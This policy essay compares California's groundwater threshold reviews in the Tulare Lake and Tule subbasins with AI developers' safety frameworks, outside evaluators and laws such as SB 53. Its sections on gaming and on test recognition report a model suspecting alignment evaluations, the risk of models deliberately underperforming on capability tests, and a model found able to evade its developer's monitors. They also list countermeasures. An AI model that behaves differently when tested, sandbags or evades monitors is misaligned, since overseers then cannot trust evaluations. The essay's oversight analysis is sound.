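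OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to redact confidential information. Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length and purpose of its pilot, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's rules on publication. Transluce's terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

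| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
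| Other limits | No company veto | No use of what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo can talk freely only to staff the company has approved (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Access to staff matters because they can point out what an evaluator has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

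The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its terms don't mention giving them to a regulator. One of METR's projects at OpenAI looks more promising. METR's staff will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They will set their own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

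Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can at least tell readers when a redaction affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These disclosures are useful because readers who know what is missing can be more cautious. But Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face is right, in comments reported by EconoTimes, that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Board staff could recount the wells in Tulare Lake from the state's records, but nobody can repeat METR's work at Anthropic unless the company gives them access.

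### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report with each new frontier model. In it, the developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

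Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would probably not have qualified, although a regulator should want early warnings like these.

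Developers who sign the EU Code of Practice send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. They describe the risks they identified, their tests and their safeguards, and they normally do so by the time the model goes on the market. For their most capable models they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must make a first report of a serious incident within a period that depends on the harm:

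- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to keep the same tests from one report to the next. Developers usually have a good reason to replace an outdated test, but doing so makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the model has changed or only the test. A developer could run both the old and new tests on the same model, much as an agency can measure an old well and its replacement together for a year.

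The public also sees less than it does under groundwater regulation. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from public records requests. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full report and the public gets a summary at most.

### A checklist for a monitoring network

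1. Does every harm, and every group of people it could affect, have at least one reading? The Tulare Lake agencies had no representative well in the shallow zone near the Kings River.
2. Do the same sites or tests appear in each report, with a reason for any that are missing? The agencies named 70 wells and reported on 49.
3. How does the operator count a missing reading? Anthropic counted an unanswered survey question as a no.
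4. Do readings, and reviews of them, arrive in time to act? The agencies measured some wells once a year, and METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came out in November.
5. Does the network cover a model before its release? Anthropic's first search of its test records missed an incident from January.
6. Would the method detect a worse result? METR was not confident that Anthropic's would.
7. Can a reader find the threshold to compare with the reading? The 2022 Tulare Lake plan referred readers to a table of subsidence thresholds that did not list any, and State Water Resources Control Board staff had to work out which figures the agencies meant.
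8. Can an outsider check the result and publish it? Transluce cannot publish what it finds about OpenAI's internal-only models.

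## How thresholds are gamed and how it shows

Even a complete and prompt monitoring network can mislead if the people it constrains game the threshold, meeting it without preventing the harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being reliable once people are judged by it.

An honest error can produce the same lenient number as deliberate gaming, and a reviewer can rarely judge intent from a plan. California's reviewers mostly describe "deficiencies" and seldom allege intent to mislead, so their findings are evidence about effects, not motives.

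The direction of an agency's errors can be a clue to its motive. Honest errors should be a mix of too strict and too lenient. If an agency makes ten unrelated judgement calls, and each is equally likely to err either way, all ten will be lenient only about once in 1,000 times (0.5<sup>10</sup>). Such a pattern is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because optimism can produce it too. Another clue is what the agency does after somebody points out the error.

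### Which wells had already failed

SGMA does not oblige local agencies to undo harm that occurred before 2015, so an agency needs to know which wells had lost their water by then. The Tule agencies put the number at 568 and left those wells out before counting the 776 at risk. (By coincidence, 568 is also the number of household wells among those 776. They are different wells.)

They relied on modelled water levels, which the California Department of Water Resources doubted, and an error in the model could hide real losses. In the ten-well example, suppose the water was really 130 feet down in 2015 but the model put it at 155. Only the 120-foot well was already dry, and a limit of 260 feet would dry up five more. The agency would report only four, because it would leave out the 150-foot well, which was still working in 2015 but dry according to the model.

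The error matters most for the many wells that failed close to the cutoff. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Tule Subbasin Probationary Hearing Final Staff Report* (2024) cites state records showing that 740 household wells in the subbasin had gone dry since 2014, 527 of them since 2015. Board staff told the agencies to use measured levels. They accepted rough estimates for budgeting repairs, but not for refusing to help an owner. In their view, a well should lose eligibility only if it had been dry continuously since before SGMA.

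In September 2024, the State Water Resources Control Board's *Designation of the Tule Groundwater Subbasin as Probationary* (2024) listed the modelled baseline as a deficiency. By then the agencies had drafted new plans, and an initial staff review suggested that the drafts had fixed the problem. A model can also overestimate the water level, which would exclude too few wells. The baseline therefore looks more like a shortcut than an attempt to game the threshold.

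### The Eastern Tule credits

A dispute over pumping credits in the same subbasin is harder to judge. In a 2021 settlement with the Friant Water Authority, which runs the Friant-Kern Canal, the Eastern Tule agency agreed to charge farmers penalties for excessive pumping and pass 91 percent of the money to the authority to help with subsidence damage. The parties expected about 1.03 million acre-feet of "transitional pumping" to bring in $220 million in penalties, or roughly $213 an acre-foot. About $200 million of that would go to the authority.

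A farm pays no penalty on water that its credits cover. Under such schemes, an agency may grant credits for a share of the basin's sustainable yield, for rain, and for river water that the farm puts underground. If the agency grants more credits, penalties fall even though farms pump as much water as before.

After four years the authority had collected only $23 million, and it blames the low total on Eastern Tule's lenient use of credits, according to the local news site SJV Water. The full sum was not yet due because the transition was still under way, but the early years should bring in the most because the extra pumping is supposed to shrink over time.

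The authority and another water district had sued in February 2024. In a press release, *Court confirms ETGSA's view of settlement agreement* (2024), Eastern Tule Groundwater Sustainability Agency argued that it had never guaranteed $200 million, because the figure applied only "if the anticipated transitional pumping" occurred. In July 2024 the court agreed with that reading and criticised the plaintiffs for quoting the clause without its condition, but it let the case continue because it needed more evidence about what the agreement meant. In 2025 a judge rejected another attempt to end the case, and a trial was set for that December, according to Aquafornia's *Friant lawsuit against groundwater agency over sinking canal will go on* (2025).

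The ruling settles less than either side would like, because Eastern Tule owes money only for penalised pumping but also runs the accounts that determine how much pumping is penalised. Staff at the State Water Resources Control Board objected that Eastern Tule credited rain using a long-term average, which may be too generous as droughts become more frequent. They also objected that it appeared to assume, inaccurately, that all the rain reached the aquifer.

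Suppose that satellites show a crop using 36 inches of water in a year, on a farm with no canal water. The long-term average rainfall is 10 inches, but this year only 4 inches fell. With a credit for average rain, the farm's groundwater use is:

36 − 10 = 26 inches

The crop must in fact have taken at least:

36 − 4 = 32 inches

On 1,000 acres, the missing 6 inches equal 500 acre-feet. At $213 per acre-foot, the error could save the farm about $106,000 in penalties. In wet years the error would go the other way, so the errors would cancel out over a long period, but only if the climate stayed the same. Board staff asked the agencies to tie rain credits to recent measurements, revise credits in light of measured pumping, and describe all the credits granted so far. The staff did not suggest that Eastern Tule had designed its credits to avoid paying the authority.

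Low penalties could also mean that farmers had cut back, as intended, but the canal's condition is some evidence against this. Parts of it had sunk about 3.5 feet since 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California cracks down on another Central Valley farm area for groundwater depletion*, which covered the Board's September 2024 hearing. The authority's chief executive, Jason Phillips, blamed Eastern Tule for failing to limit pumping. Eastern Tule's manager, Rogelio Caudillo, replied that the agency was making progress and asked for more time. Eastern Tule also presented a slide, which SJV Water reproduced, on its tiered limits for overdraft pumping. Board member Laurel Firestone thought these limits "aren't kicking in fast enough".

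She was probably right about the limits. The case against the credits is weaker, because clay can keep compacting for years after pumping slows, and wet years may have reduced pumping regardless of the accounts. To tell whether the credits were lenient or owners really held back, an outsider would need to compare how much each well pumped with the credits its owner held. In 2024 none of the subbasin's agencies required meters. The State Water Resources Control Board then ordered them for all pumping near the canal except small household use.

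### Percentages of what?

Eight other Tule agencies asked the Board in 2025 to excuse their farmers from state reporting and fees, and sent figures to show that they were managing well. State Water Resources Control Board's *Review of Requests for Exclusion from Probationary Reporting and Fees, Tule Subbasin* (2026) sets these out. Three of the agencies show how a high percentage can mislead:

| Agency | Wells registered | Wells metered | Users within their pumping allocation |
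|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Tule | 94% | 49% | 96% |
| Pixley | 96% | 53% | 91% |
| Terra Bella | 100% | 100% | Not provided |

For Lower Tule and Pixley, the first column actually shows the percentage of land served by registered wells. If one well serves 900 acres and nine others share 100, registering only the first gives a score of 90 percent and leaves nine of the ten wells unregistered. Terra Bella's rules do not make clear who must have a meter, so its 100 percent may not include every well.

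The metering figures also make the allocation figures less reassuring. An agency can use satellite data to estimate pumping from the amount of water crops use. But satellite data cannot show which aquifer the water came from, and pumping from one aquifer may cause far more sinking than pumping from another. Board staff concluded that where few wells had meters, it was unclear whether the allocations were working everywhere.

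A developer can game a threshold without making a false statement, so reviewers need to ask for the denominator of any reported percentage. An AI developer that reports monitoring 99 percent of its agents' activity should have to explain whether that means 99 percent of agents, of conversations, or of the actions that could do harm.

### Testing weakly, reading narrowly and revising late

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test can give the model one attempt and no tools, which lowers the score without falsifying anything. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, reran tests that Meta had published, giving a model several attempts and tools such as a debugger. On one group of tests, the score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum.

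Meta had no safety threshold to stay under at the time, so this was an ordinary limitation of early testing. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer deliberately made a weak effort to draw out a model's capabilities, and it would be hard to prove because a careless test and a dishonest one look the same in a report.

One possible case of narrow reading involves OpenAI. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for oversight of AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyberattack, and The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI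 may have meant the narrower rule all along, but outsiders could not have known that from the text.

The best-documented late revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research. If this was gaming, it did not work for long, because nine months later the company announced that it had met the new threshold. Anthropic's version history shows that the timing was convenient, but not whether the reasons were good.

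### Keeping a model under a compute limit

Developers could also game a legal threshold for training compute by counting each stage of training separately. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning. Each figure is under California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> is over it. SB 53 prevents this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run.

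A less obvious method is to train a large model, keep it inside the company, and use its answers to train a smaller one for release. The large model might take 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the small one 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the small one would still have much of the large one's ability. The developer would still fall under SB 53 because of the large model, but it could argue that the model it released was not a "frontier model" and needed no report of its own. An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which would include producing those answers, but it does not mention the computing used to train the large model.

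Developers have good commercial reasons to train small models this way, since small models are cheaper to run. No regulator or researcher appears to have documented a developer doing it to escape a legal limit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is under the Californian limit, but OpenAI released it the month before the governor signed SB 53, so the law is unlikely to be the reason. But such a case could easily go unnoticed, because regulators cannot independently check developers' figures.

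### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks, including OpenAI's, allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival does less. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar provision, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

Such clauses are sensible in one respect, since strict filters on one company's model will prevent fewer attacks if anyone can already get help with a weapon from another's. But the company that benefits from relaxing its safeguards also judges whether the extra risk is small. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, so how far it can relax its safeguards depends on how weak the rival's are. If every developer promised only to be a little better than the worst, the worst would in effect set the standard for all of them. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use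 of its clause.

Neighbouring groundwater agencies accuse each other of allowing too much pumping. Lower Tule and Pixley wrote to Tri-County that its policies let one water district pump far more than was sustainable. Tri-County replied that Lower Tule and Pixley were granting allocations of 550 to 600 percent of the sustainable yield. The State Water Resources Control Board received copies of the letters, and its staff could compare the agencies without deciding who had started the dispute. They calculated how much water each agency's area had gained or lost, excluding underground flows to and from its neighbours. From 2020 to 2024, Pixley lost 5.28 acre-feet per acre and Tri-County lost 4.80, while Lower Tule gained 0.45.

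Staff cautioned that these figures are hard to interpret on their own. Still, the method is good because an agency cannot use a worse neighbour as an excuse. An AI regulator could similarly ask how much risk a model would add if its rivals had kept their safeguards.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer did not program it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison than groundwater. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had programmed the cars to detect an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. Measuring a well does not change its water level. A farmer who knows when the technician is coming might switch off a nearby pump, but a surprise visit or a permanent sensor would deal with that.

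The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it a chance to break a rule unobserved. If a model thinks it is being watched, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave unobserved.

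The figure does not show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. Considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. It also matters how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. Suppose that it handles 1,000 tests and 1,000 real tasks, and suspects a test in 960 of the tests:

| Real tasks in which it also suspects a test | How often its suspicion is right |
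|---|---|
| 50 | 95% |
| 900 | 52% |

A model that can distinguish tests from real work could behave well only in tests. But if a model treats nearly everything as a possible test, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Capability thresholds depend on a different kind of test, one that measures what a model can do rather than what it chooses to do. A model can easily recognise a virology exam, but doing so gives it no knowledge of virology, so the danger is that it will deliberately score low. To do that, it would need a reason to hold back and the ability to do so unnoticed. When OpenAI's staff pushed Astra to evade their monitors, they found that it had this ability. The Institute's finding is about suspicion in alignment tests, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2's capability scores were too low. But it means evaluators cannot assume that a model would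 have trouble realising when holding back might matter.

### Signs and countermeasures

An outsider can rarely prove gaming, but each route leaves something to look for:

| Route | Visible sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient baseline | Measurements from the baseline date disagree with the estimate | Use measured data, and never refuse help on the strength of an estimate |
| Generous credits | Penalties fall while the ground keeps sinking | Meter the pumping and publish the credits |
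| Weak elicitation | Users or outside testers soon get much higher scores | Disclose tools, attempts and hours, and pay an outside team to beat the score |
| Narrow reading | The company explains a term only after a model meets its broader meaning | Have an outsider settle the meaning before testing starts |
| Late revision | The change comes just after the company reports being close | Judge models already in training by both versions |
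| Compute accounting | A model performs like others trained with far more compute | Count every stage of training, and add a trigger that depends on test results |
| Competitor clause | The company cites a rival when it weakens a safeguard | Require outside confirmation and an expiry date |
| Test recognition | The model behaves better in tests than in use, or its score jumps after brief training on similar tasks | Build tests from real work, and train a copy of the model before the final measurement |

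Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. For example, users may get higher scores because they have found a better technique since the release. Treating every sign as proof of guilt would encourage developers to disclose less, so a regulator should measure again before imposing a penalty.

It also helps to have a second measure that fails in a different way from the first. The Tule agencies' 2024 drafts include one for falling water levels. Under their joint agreement, an undesirable result occurs if readings break the minimum threshold three times or if 38 wells go dry in a year. An agency that had set its thresholds too low could not then report success while its residents' wells failed. Tri-County's own draft gave the figures as five breaches and 54 dry wells, which would have let it reach a more lenient conclusion than its neighbours. Staff at the State Water Resources Control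 Board noticed the difference because they compared the draft with the joint agreement.

An AI regulator could pair a test of a model's cyberattack capability with a count of real attacks that used the model. If attacks rose while the score stayed low, someone would have to explain the difference. Counting would not work for engineered pandemics, so the second measure would have to be another test, preferably one designed by someone other than the developer.

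## Who reviews a threshold and how disputes are settled

A reviewer can do little about a badly drawn threshold without the power to send it back. California gives that power first to the Department and then to the Board, and anyone who thinks the Board has gone too far can sue. The dispute over the Tulare Lake subbasin has gone through all of these stages and is still in court nearly seven years after the local agencies submitted their first plan.

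### How the Department reviews a plan

The Department has two years to assess a new plan. It can approve the plan, find it "incomplete" if the agencies could probably fix the problems in time, or find it "inadequate". When staff find a plan incomplete, they list its deficiencies and write a corrective action for each, and the agencies have up to 180 days to revise. The Department then approves the new version or, after consulting the Board, finds it inadequate. In Tulare Lake the steps took this long:

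| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | The agencies submit their plan |
| 28 January 2022 | The Department finds it incomplete |
| 27 July 2022 | The agencies submit a revised plan on the last permitted day |
| 2 March 2023 | The Department finds the revised plan inadequate |
| 16 April 2024 | The Board puts the basin on probation |

Under probation, most people who pump groundwater must report their pumping to the state and pay it fees, and the Board may later write its own plan for the basin.

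The second review is narrower than the first. According to the California Department of Water Resources' *Inadequate Determination of the Revised 2020 Groundwater Sustainability Plan* (2023), staff check only whether the agencies have corrected the listed deficiencies, and they ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. This is fair to the agencies, who know exactly what they have to fix. But if staff overlook a flaw in the first review, they will not look for it in the second.

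Tulare Lake also failed on procedure. Four of its five agencies had adopted one version of the revised plan and the fifth, Southwest Kings, had adopted another, without the agreement the law requires when a basin has more than one plan. The Department found the plan inadequate for that reason alone in October 2022. The Board asked the Department to finish the technical review anyway. This was sensible, because otherwise the agencies would not have learned whether their thresholds were acceptable. Southwest Kings adopted the common version that December.

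### What "substantial compliance" requires

The California Department of Water Resources reviews a groundwater sustainability plan for "substantial compliance" with the state's regulations. The Department's *Incomplete Determination of the 2020 Tulare Lake Subbasin Groundwater Sustainability Plan* (2022) explains that the supporting information must be detailed enough, and the analysis thorough and reasonable enough, for the Department to evaluate the plan. Any remaining discrepancy must be too small to materially affect the basin's chance of becoming sustainable or the Department's ability to assess that chance. The regulations leave these questions to "the judgment of the Department".

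Approval means only that credible evidence supports the agencies' assumptions, and staff might have chosen different ones. Staff do not recalculate the agencies' figures or do their own geological analysis.

In the ten-well example, suppose an agency sets its limit at 160 feet, which leaves two wells dry. It explains that it consulted the owners, that one well was already dry, and that it will pay to replace the other. A reviewer who would have preferred 145 feet should still approve the plan. But the reviewer should reject a limit of 260 feet if the agency's only reason is a forecast of pumping, even if the forecast is accurate.

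This standard suits a regulator with less local knowledge than the people it regulates, and it would suit AI for the same reason. A reviewer who does not know how much help with a biological weapon is too much can still notice that a developer has not explained its own answer. But a reviewer who never redoes a calculation can miss an error in one that looks well supported. Even an approval can come with recommended corrections, which the agencies should normally make by their first five-year evaluation.

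Six basins in the San Joaquin Valley failed the second review in March 2023: Chowchilla, Delta-Mendota, Kaweah, Kern, Tulare Lake and Tule. On the same day, the Department approved plans for six other basins that it had also found incomplete a year earlier. Half of the plans therefore passed on the second attempt, which suggests that a specific list of faults and a deadline can work.

Agencies can also recover from a finding of "inadequate". The Board postponed its decision on Kern to give the agencies more time, then returned the subbasin to the Department's oversight in September 2025 without putting it on probation (State Water Board, *Kern County Subbasin avoids probation under SGMA and returns to DWR oversight*). Delta-Mendota followed in April 2026, according to the law firm Baker Manock (2026).

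### The Farm Bureau's case against the Board

Tulare Lake was the first basin the Board put on probation. In May 2024 the Kings County Farm Bureau, which represents local farmers, and two landowners sued to overturn the decision. They mainly objected, in their *Petition for Writ of Mandate and Verified Complaint*, that the Board had conducted a second review that the law did not provide for. They argued that once the Department had found the plan inadequate, the Board could only choose whether to call a hearing on probation. Instead, its staff investigated the basin and added deficiencies that the Department had not named.

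The Board cited 31 deficiencies in its decision, while the Department had found three. Part of the difference is in the counting, because the Department's three were broad (water levels, subsidence and water quality) and the Board's staff divided the same subjects into smaller parts. The Department had also warned the agencies in its 2022 letter that the Board might identify more deficiencies if the revised plan failed. Still, some of the findings were new, and an agency that had spent 180 days working through the Department's list could reasonably feel that the state had changed its requirements.

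The Farm Bureau also challenged the evidence for particular findings, such as the staff's count of household wells that would go dry if groundwater fell to the agencies' thresholds. It objected that staff had used a database they admitted was incomplete and had not published their calculations, so nobody could check the count. If that is right, the criticism is serious, because the Board was faulting the agencies for much the same thing. The state could easily fix the problem by publishing the list of wells and its method.

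Another, weaker objection came from the Farm Bureau, which denied that changing the monitoring wells from year to year could hide undesirable results as long as each well represented its area. But if an agency leaves a representative well out of its report, readers lose the reading for that whole area.

In the rest of its complaint, the Farm Bureau called the Board's working methods "underground regulations", meaning rules an agency applies without formally adopting them. It also argued that the Board had failed to notify landowners properly and that the fees were an unconstitutional tax. Staff had drafted the resolution more than a week before the hearing, where local managers had an hour to present their case.

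### What the courts have decided

In September 2024 Judge Kathy Ciuffini granted a preliminary injunction that stopped the Board from enforcing probation anywhere in the basin until the case was over. She wrote that the Board's actions "have not been transparent", according to a CalMatters article republished by Maven's Notebook (2024).

The Board appealed, and in October 2025 the Fifth District Court of Appeal reversed the injunction in two opinions. AALRR's *SWRCB Authority & SGMA Enforcement* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the court's answers to the main claims:

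| The Farm Bureau's claim | The appeal court's answer |
|---|---|
| The Board used underground regulations | Dismissed, because the Water Code exempts decisions on probation from the usual rule-making procedure |
| The fees are an unlawful tax | Dismissed, because people must pay a disputed tax first and then sue for a refund |
| The Board failed to notify known pumpers | Not enough evidence to support an injunction |
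| The Board exceeded its authority by reviewing revised plans | The Board has an implied power to do so, to decide whether a basin can leave probation |
| The Board should have considered two agencies separately | The claim has merit |

The fourth answer comes closest to the dispute over added deficiencies but does not settle it. The Board's power to judge whether a revised plan is good enough to end probation implies that it may form its own view of a plan, but not necessarily that it may impose probation for faults it found itself. SJV Water's *Appellate court tanks injunction that had held off state groundwater intervention* reports that the Farm Bureau's director, Dusty Ference, said the Bureau's central challenges had survived, including the claim that the Board had exceeded its authority. In February 2026, the California Supreme Court declined to review the appeal court's reversal.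 Solis (2026), in *State supreme court declines to hear groundwater case out of Kings County*, quotes Ference as saying that this "narrows the causes of action" but does not end the case.

The claim about the two agencies depends on the law's "good actor" clause, which requires the Board to exclude from probation any part of a basin where the local agency demonstrates compliance with the sustainability goal. The Tri-County and Southwest Kings agencies had asked for this exclusion. The Board had argued that no part of the basin could qualify, because all five agencies shared one inadequate plan. The appeal court disagreed and held that the Board had "wholly failed to consider" the two agencies' evidence. The court decided only that the Board had to consider that evidence, not that the agencies were good actors.

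The case then returned to Kings County, where a new judge, Shane Burns, granted a much smaller injunction on 12 August 2026. It protects only those two agencies' territories. The State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026) confirms that pumpers elsewhere in the basin must still report and pay. Burns refused to block the fees, again because of the "pay first" rule, according to SJV Water's *Kings County judge allows state to move ahead with groundwater fees*. He set the bond, the money a party puts up in case an injunction turns out to be wrong, at one dollar, as Western Water's *Court pauses probation for two water agencies* (2026) notes.

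Burns heard the full case on 6 and 7 October and gave no date for his decision (Lopez, 2026, *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling*). He does not appear to have ruled since, so it is still undecided whether the Board may add deficiencies of its own.

The litigation has hurt both sides. The first injunction lasted more than 13 months, and during that time Board staff stopped working with the local agencies on their plans. The agencies still set pumping limits, established fines, and required farmers to register wells and report pumping. But they had to revise their thresholds without knowing whether the reviewer would accept them.

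### Eight agencies that asked for an exemption

The Tule agencies have used a different provision, which lets the Board excuse pumpers from state reporting and fees if a local programme "adequately manages" their part of the basin. An exemption leaves the basin on probation, and the Board can refuse to grant one. Two Tule agencies, Delano-Earlimart and Kern-Tulare, already had exemptions when eight more applied in September 2025.

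On 21 April 2026 the Board refused all eight by five votes to none. In State Water Board's *Resolution No. 2026-0015* (2026), it acknowledged that the agencies had improved their management but remained concerned about how they were managing their areas and what an exemption would do to the rest of the subbasin. Four of the eight had lost water since 2015, so those refusals are easy to understand. The other four had gained water, and State Water Board's *Sustainable Groundwater Management Act* (2026), the staff's presentation at the hearing, shows what was missing or worrying in their cases:

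| Agency | Water gained per acre, 2015 to 2024 | Example of a gap or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Porterville | 11.00 acre-feet | Gave no figures for well registration, meters or pumping allocations |
| Vandalia | 8.51 acre-feet | Requires neither well registration nor meters |
| Terra Bella | 6.86 acre-feet | Gave no figure for compliance with allocations |
| Lower Tule | 0.42 acre-feet | Has the most sinking recorded in California since 2015, up to 7.7 feet |

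An agency can therefore have a healthy water balance and still fail, because it has to prove that its management is working. Porterville may well be managing its groundwater properly, but the Board could not tell from these figures whether wet years or local rules had produced the healthy balance.

The most technical argument concerned "critical head", the groundwater level needed to keep clay from compacting. Staff estimated this level at nine sites in the lower aquifer. The agencies' minimum threshold was above it at only one site, and at the other eight the threshold would have to rise by 24 to 194 feet. Local managers told the Board that such increases were unrealistic. They also pointed out that the Board had not applied the same standard to plans it had accepted from other sinking regions, according to SJV Water's *State board denies requests by Tulare County farmers to be exempted*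 (2026).

The staff have the stronger case on the physics, since a threshold below critical head allows the ground to keep sinking without a breach. The complaint about consistency is harder to dismiss. Staff had asked the agencies to identify critical levels in August 2025, about a month before the applications were due, but the thresholds dated from the 2024 plans. A reviewer can raise its standard as the science improves, but it should apply the new standard to everyone and allow time to meet it.

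Agri-Pulse's *Farmers push back on state groundwater oversight* reports that farmers also argued the fees punished people who had already obeyed local rules. Jennifer Spaletta, a lawyer for Lower Tule and Pixley, said that the staff report contained errors a phone call could have cleared up. The Board's vice chair, Dorene D'Adamo, largely agreed and told staff to "pick up the phone", but she still voted to refuse the exemptions.

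Board members also wondered whether the two earlier exemptions had been a mistake. Laurel Firestone thought they had "kind of backfired" by encouraging agencies to separate from their neighbours when the basin needed one coordinated plan. The subbasin now has 13 agencies, up from seven at the time of the first plans, though 11 have since agreed to write a single plan. Handling the requests also took staff time that could have gone into fixing the plans. An AI regulator that promises lighter reporting to careful developers should expect to spend much of its time deciding which developers qualify.

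### Who can reject an AI developer's threshold

No AI regulator has a procedure quite like the Department's. The three main laws give officials rather different powers:

| Law | Who receives the framework | What officials can judge | Whether they can reject a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office receives it in full from developers who signed the Code of Practice | Whether the developer has adequately assessed and reduced systemic risks | Not by a routine approval, but the European Commission can require changes or restrict the model |
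| California's SB 53 | The public, with redactions | Whether the developer has published what the Act requires, told the truth and followed its own framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, with redactions | Much the same as in California | No |

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The Commission's power to test models goes further than the Department's review, because the Department does not redo an agency's analysis. But the Commission does not have to publish a verdict on each framework.

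SB 53 does not assign anyone to approve a developer's framework or changes to it. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules or makes false statements about its risks, but the court would not have to decide whether those rules were adequate.

New York came closer to setting a substantive standard. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could then have ruled that a developer's threshold was too lenient, even if its own framework allowed the release. Legislators later agreed amendments with the governor that dropped the ban and brought the law into line with California's. The amendments also provide for an oversight office in the state's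 Department of Financial Services, but the law does not take effect until January 2027.

So far, none of these regulators appears to have publicly rejected a threshold. The closest case is The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. California does not appear to have published a decision.

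Even a ruling against OpenAI would settle only the meaning of an ambiguous sentence in its framework. If the framework had clearly exempted models like this one from the extra safeguards, The Midas Project would have had no case, although the model would have been just as dangerous. A reviewer with the Department's powers would have found the sentence before anyone had to apply it to a model, called the framework incomplete and told OpenAI to say which reading it intended.

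Nobody should copy the Department's timetable, however. The Tulare Lake agencies waited 37 months between submitting their plan and learning that the revised version had failed. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, the number of doublings during such a review would be:

37 ÷ 3.6 = about 10

Ten doublings would multiply task length by roughly 1,000. An AI regulator would need to finish its first review in weeks. That may be feasible, since a framework is dozens of pages long, while some groundwater plans run to thousands, and a reviewer can look for undefined terms without testing a model.

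### The public record

California's record for Tulare Lake alone includes two versions of the plan, the Department's written reasons for rejecting each, the Board's own findings, a recorded vote and two published appeal opinions. A researcher can see which threshold the agencies proposed, why the state objected and what the agencies changed. For AI, the public has the companies' frameworks, some evaluators' reports and one unresolved complaint. No regulator seems to have published a decision explaining why an AI threshold is or is not good enough.

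The gap exists partly because SB 53 is new. It has been in force for 11 months, and the Tulare Lake agencies were also still waiting for an answer 11 months after submitting their first plan. But waiting will not close the gap in California or New York, because neither state's AI law requires anyone to write such a decision. SB 53 does require annual public summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, starting in 2027, but the state will combine the figures and remove the names, so readers will probably be unable to tell which company's threshold failed.

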